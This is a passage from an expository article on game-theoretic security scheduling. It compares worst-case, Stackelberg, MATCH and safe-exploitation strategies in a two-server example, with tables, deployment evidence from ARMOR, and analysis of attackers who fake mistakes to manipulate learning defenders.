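The defender needs data only on its own losses. It doesn't have to estimate the attacker's precision, beliefs or motives, which is a great advantage when attacks are rare and attackers hide. The guarantee also holds if the attacker learns, changes its methods or spreads false information. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) points out that deception can fail completely against a player who happens to use the worst-case strategy for the true game. Behavioural models lack this guarantee, and in Kar and colleagues' poaching game the established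 ones did worse than the worst-case strategy in the second round.

The guarantee limits only the average loss, so a single attack can still cause a loss of 4. It also depends on the defender's estimate of its own losses. If server A were really worth 6, a defender who covers it 80% of the time could lose 1.2 on average. The defender must also carry out the plan. If the cover were missing one day in ten, A would be covered only 72% of the time, and an attacker who knew this could gain 1.12 on average.

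### What deployed schedules have achieved

ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport program, is the best-known system that assumes full rationality. It schedules checkpoints and dog patrols inside the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that police can override these schedules. ARMOR's Stackelberg model includes several types of attacker, and experts have to estimate each type's payoffs and the airport's losses.

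Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), members of the ARMOR team, report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that, in the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the airport better than six teams that choose terminals uniformly at random. ARMOR's schedules also beat uniform randomisation in laboratory games with human attackers, often by a wide margin. But uniform randomisation is a weak benchmark. In the two-server example, a defender who randomises uniformly loses 2 on average, while one who covers each server in proportion to its value arrives at p = 0.8 without any game theory.

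There is less evidence from the field. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". Nobody knows how many weapons police would have found on a different schedule, or whether any of the drivers planned an attack. The airport also changed several things at once. Police had previously run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, but with ARMOR and a larger budget they ran several and moved them during the day. Any improvement could have come from the extra checkpoints, or simply from abandoning a predictable order. Deterrence, perhaps the main benefit, is almost impossible to measure because nobody can count attacks that never happen.

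Field use doesn't clearly favour assuming a fully rational attacker either. According to Rahman and colleagues, the Coast Guard's harbour patrol program, PROTECT, was the first field use of quantal response in security games.

### What the guarantee gives up

At p = 0.8, an attack on either server causes a loss of 0.8 on average, so the defender gains nothing when the attacker makes a mistake. In *Game theoretic framework for cyber-physical system security incorporating bounded rationality*, Zhu (2019) finds that defenders can often do better by departing from the worst-case strategy when both sides have limited information and computing power.

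Any departure makes the defender exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines exploitability as the amount a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game. The table compares four bets in the two-server example. The last column gives the probability the defender must assign to the assumed attacker for the bet to be worthwhile, if the only alternative is a rational attacker who knows or anticipates the coverage.

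| Assumed attacker | Cover on A | Loss if right | Loss if attacker is rational | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, λ = 1 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.93 | 58% |
| Distorts probabilities, α = 0.5 | 93% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 20% |
| Follows the scoring rule | 69% | 0.73 | 1.24 | 86% |
| Deceived, can't watch | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 25% |

In the first row, the defender gains about 0.09 if the attacker is noisy and loses an extra 0.13 if it is rational. The bet is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a noisy attacker exceeds 0.13/(0.13 + 0.09), which is 58% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The defender needs less confidence to make a more cautious bet. Just above p = 0.8, each extra percentage point of cover reduces the loss against the noisy attacker by 0.015 and increases the loss against the rational one by 0.01, so a small increase is worthwhile once the chance of a noisy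 attacker exceeds 40%.

Always covering A reduces the defender's loss by 0.6 if the attacker is deceived and increases it by 0.2 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of deception is above 25%. The scoring rule needs much better evidence because it moves cover away from the valuable server. Each percentage point of cover below 80% on that server lets a rational attacker gain an extra 0.04, four times as much as each point above 80%.

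### When the two sides value targets differently

The argument for assuming full rationality is weaker outside zero-sum games, because planning for a rational attacker differs from planning for the worst. Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that the defender loses 9 from a successful attack on A but the attacker still gains only 4. The worst-case strategy sets 9(1 − p) = p, giving p = 0.9 and a guaranteed loss of 0.9. It protects against an attacker who would hit A purely to hurt the defender. A rational attacker prefers B when p is above 0.8, so the Stackelberg strategy stops at p = 0.8, with a predicted loss of 0.8.

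At exactly 0.8 the attacker is indifferent, and the prediction relies on the convention that it chooses B. If it chose A, the defender would lose 1.8. Rahman and colleagues prove that a logit attacker, however precise, splits its attacks equally between exactly tied targets. The average loss would then be 1.3, which the convention understates by 0.5. Ties are common in computer networks, where several machines may have the same vulnerability. In the two simulated games that Rahman and colleagues analysed, the convention overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point in one and about 17 points in the other. But Taylor and colleagues found that the tie rule hardly mattered for ARMOR's dog patrols, so the size of the problem depends on the game.

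MATCH, the rival to logit planning in the laboratory experiments, addresses this weakness without estimating λ. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, let an attacker's mistake cost the defender at most β times what it costs the attacker. In the example, a mistaken attack on A costs the attacker p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, and costs the defender an extra 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p. With β = 1, the defender raises p until the two are equal:

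5p − 4 = 9 − 10p, so p = 13/15 ≈ 0.87.

At β = 0 the method gives the worst-case strategy, and as β grows it approaches the Stackelberg strategy.

| Strategy | Cover on A | Loss if B is hit | Loss if A is hit | Loss to logit attacker, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 80% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 87% | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Worst-case | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best against logit attacker | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

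An attacker's mistake causes a third less damage under MATCH than under the Stackelberg strategy, but in this game the worst-case strategy performs even better against the noisy attacker. In the original zero-sum example, an attacker's mistake can never hurt the defender, so MATCH always gives p = 0.8.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 363 people, who played 8,823 games. In 100 new payoff sets, it did significantly better than the logit strategy in 42 and significantly worse in 6. They then estimated λ again for 15 of the sets. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so an estimate from one game may be useless in another. Even when the logit strategy used the new estimates, MATCH did better in eight sets and about as well in seven. However, the retest favoured MATCH because it used only sets where MATCH had already won.

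### Exploiting an attacker on a risk budget

Poker researchers faced the same problem with opponents who play badly but may be better than they look. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) explains the restricted Nash response, in which a player solves a modified game where the opponent must follow the behavioural model with a given probability and otherwise plays freely.

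Suppose the two-server defender thinks there is a probability r that the attacker is deceived and so hits A 80% of the time. If r is below 0.25, an undeceived attacker can choose its attacks so that A receives 20% of the total, and the defender's solution is still to cover A with probability p = 0.8. If r is above 0.25, A receives more than 20% of attacks even if the undeceived attacker always hits B, so the defender always covers A. The first table shows this jump from 80% to 100% at the 25% threshold.

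A defender who wants to avoid such a jump can limit the worst-case loss instead. An ε-safe best response is the best reply to the model among strategies whose worst-case loss exceeds the value of the game by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, the defender covers A 85% of the time and loses an average of 0.65 against the deceived attacker and at most 0.85 against any attacker. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a restricted Nash response is always an ε-safe best response for some ε, and extends the idea to games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum.

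Safe exploitation, in the sense used in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), is stricter because the player must still guarantee at least the value of the game while trying to profit from the opponent's mistakes. In a repeated game, players can do this by risking only what they have already gained from the opponent's earlier mistakes. This is impossible in the two-server example, because at p = 0.8 both attacks cause the same loss and the defender never gains anything to risk.

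The defender can exploit the attacker without giving up the guarantee if it also owns a server C worth 0.5. The worst-case strategy leaves C uncovered, since an attack there causes a loss smaller than the guaranteed 0.8 per round. If the attacker wastes an attack on C, the defender loses 0.3 less than the guarantee allows and can always cover A in the next round. The loss over the two rounds is at most 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, still below the guaranteed 1.6.

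In large games, players usually know only an approximate equilibrium, so they can't guarantee the game's exact value. Jeary and Turrini replace that value with the worst result the player's approximate strategy allows. For example, a two-server defender whose approximate solution is p = 0.78 can guarantee only that its loss won't exceed 0.88. Any p from 0.78 to 0.88 meets the same guarantee, and p = 0.88 reduces the loss to a noisy attacker to about 0.72. The defender can exploit the attacker this way only because it accepts a weaker guarantee than the exact equilibrium would give.

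Tests in other games show why a budget is useful. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) finds that robust responses can exploit weak opponents with little added risk, but that the added risk can exceed the gain when the opponent is close to optimal. *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games* takes another cautious approach when the attacker's dislike of risk is unknown. It minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the actual result and the best result possible against that attacker. For the two servers, this again gives p = 0.8.

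### Attackers who pretend to make mistakes

A defender who learns from past attacks gives the attacker a reason to choose targets deceptively. In *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues give an example with two targets. Against a rational attacker, the defender always covers target 1 and earns 10, while the attacker earns 1. If the attacker instead chooses targets at random, the defender concludes that λ is 0. Leaving target 2 open would now lose the defender 100 about half the time, so the defender moves all the cover there. The defender's average payoff falls to −9.5, and the attacker's rises to 4.5.

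They also prove that in a zero-sum game, an attacker can't gain by imitating a logit player if it has to keep doing so. In the two-server example, an attacker that always behaves as if λ = 1 earns 0.71 instead of 0.8.

But a real attacker can fake a limitation and then stop pretending. While the defender covers A 80% of the time, the attacker loses nothing by faking noise, because it earns 0.8 whatever its pattern of attacks. Once the defender raises coverage of A to 93%, the attacker switches to B and earns 0.93. An attacker that instead pretends to believe the planted documents attacks A 80% of the time until the defender always covers A, then attacks B every time and earns 1.0.

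Learning from past attacks can also be dangerous for a defender who doesn't model how the attacker thinks. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study opponents who respond to how often a player has used each action. Suppose the two-server defender uses fictitious play, always covering the server whose protection would have prevented the most total loss from past attacks. An attacker who knows this rule can repeat a cycle of one attack on A and four on B and always hit an undefended server. The attacker earns 8 every five attacks, or 1.6 per attack, which is twice the value of the game. The attack log still shows 20% of attacks on A, the same share as in Nash equilibrium.

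Ahmadi and colleagues measure the gains from deception against the best fixed mixed strategy the deceiver could announce openly, and show that in some games these gains are unbounded. Finding the best deceptive sequence is NP-hard in general, but this difficulty offers little protection against deception in a game with two servers.

One remedy, proposed by Nguyen, Vu and their co-authors, is for the defender to commit in advance to a rule that assigns a coverage plan to each estimated value of λ. The rule is chosen with the attacker's best pretence in mind. In simulations with up to 100 targets, this greatly reduced the defender's losses, and the attacker's best choice was to behave almost rationally. The calculation took about 25 minutes for the largest games. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) uses a logit formula differently, to make the policy's choice among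 the attacker's equally good responses uncertain, so that a manipulator can't count on the response it wants.

When an attacker can change its apparent rationality between rounds, an adaptive defender can plan for the most harmful behaviour the attacker could still adopt. If the two-server defender knows that the attacker's precision can't exceed 2, covering A about 86% of the time limits the average loss to about 0.75, because a less precise attacker does less damage at that coverage. If the attacker might be perfectly rational, the same reasoning gives p = 0.8 again. A risk budget of ε = 0.05 also keeps the average loss from exceeding 0.85, however the attacker pretends to behave.

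### What each approach needs

The table compares what a defender must measure and compute under each approach, and gives an example of what can go wrong. The Stackelberg example uses the variation in which the defender's loss at A is 9.

| Approach | What to measure | What to compute | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Own losses | A linear program | Loss of 1.20 if A is really worth 6 |
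| Stackelberg | Both sides' payoffs | A linear program for each target; harder with several attacker types | Loss of 1.80, not 0.80, if an indifferent attacker hits A |
| Commitment to a noisy attacker | Both sides' payoffs and past choices, to estimate λ | A search from many starting points | Loss of 0.93, not 0.71 |
| Gestalt Nash | Returns, costs, influences and attention budgets | Repeated rounds of ranking neighbours and adjusting investment | A regulator blames inattention for underspending that has another cause |
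| Evolutionary | Payoffs and how each side adapts | Equations for change over time | Loss of about 2.5 if an attacker spots the low point of a cycle |
| Hypergame | The attacker's beliefs and ability to watch | An equilibrium for each perceived game | Loss of 1.00, not 0.20, if the attacker knows the truth |
| Berk-Nash | Past attacks and a list of possible models | Bayesian updating, and planning that grows rapidly with each step ahead | Loss of 1.00 in every round when the defender expects 0.50 |

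For a small network, measuring the attacker's rationality is usually harder than computing a strategy. The defender can't even tell from attack records collected under the worst-case strategy whether the attacker is rational, because at p = 0.8 a rational attacker may divide its attacks in any way.

To find out which kind of attacker it faces, the defender has to give up part of the guarantee. At p = 0.9, a rational attacker who isn't pretending never hits A, while a logit attacker with λ = 1 hits it 38% of the time. Ten attacks would reveal the logit attacker with about 99% probability, and the test would add at most 1.0 to the defender's total expected loss. Pretending would also now reduce a rational attacker's payoff, from 0.9 to 0.4 each time it hits A to look noisy.
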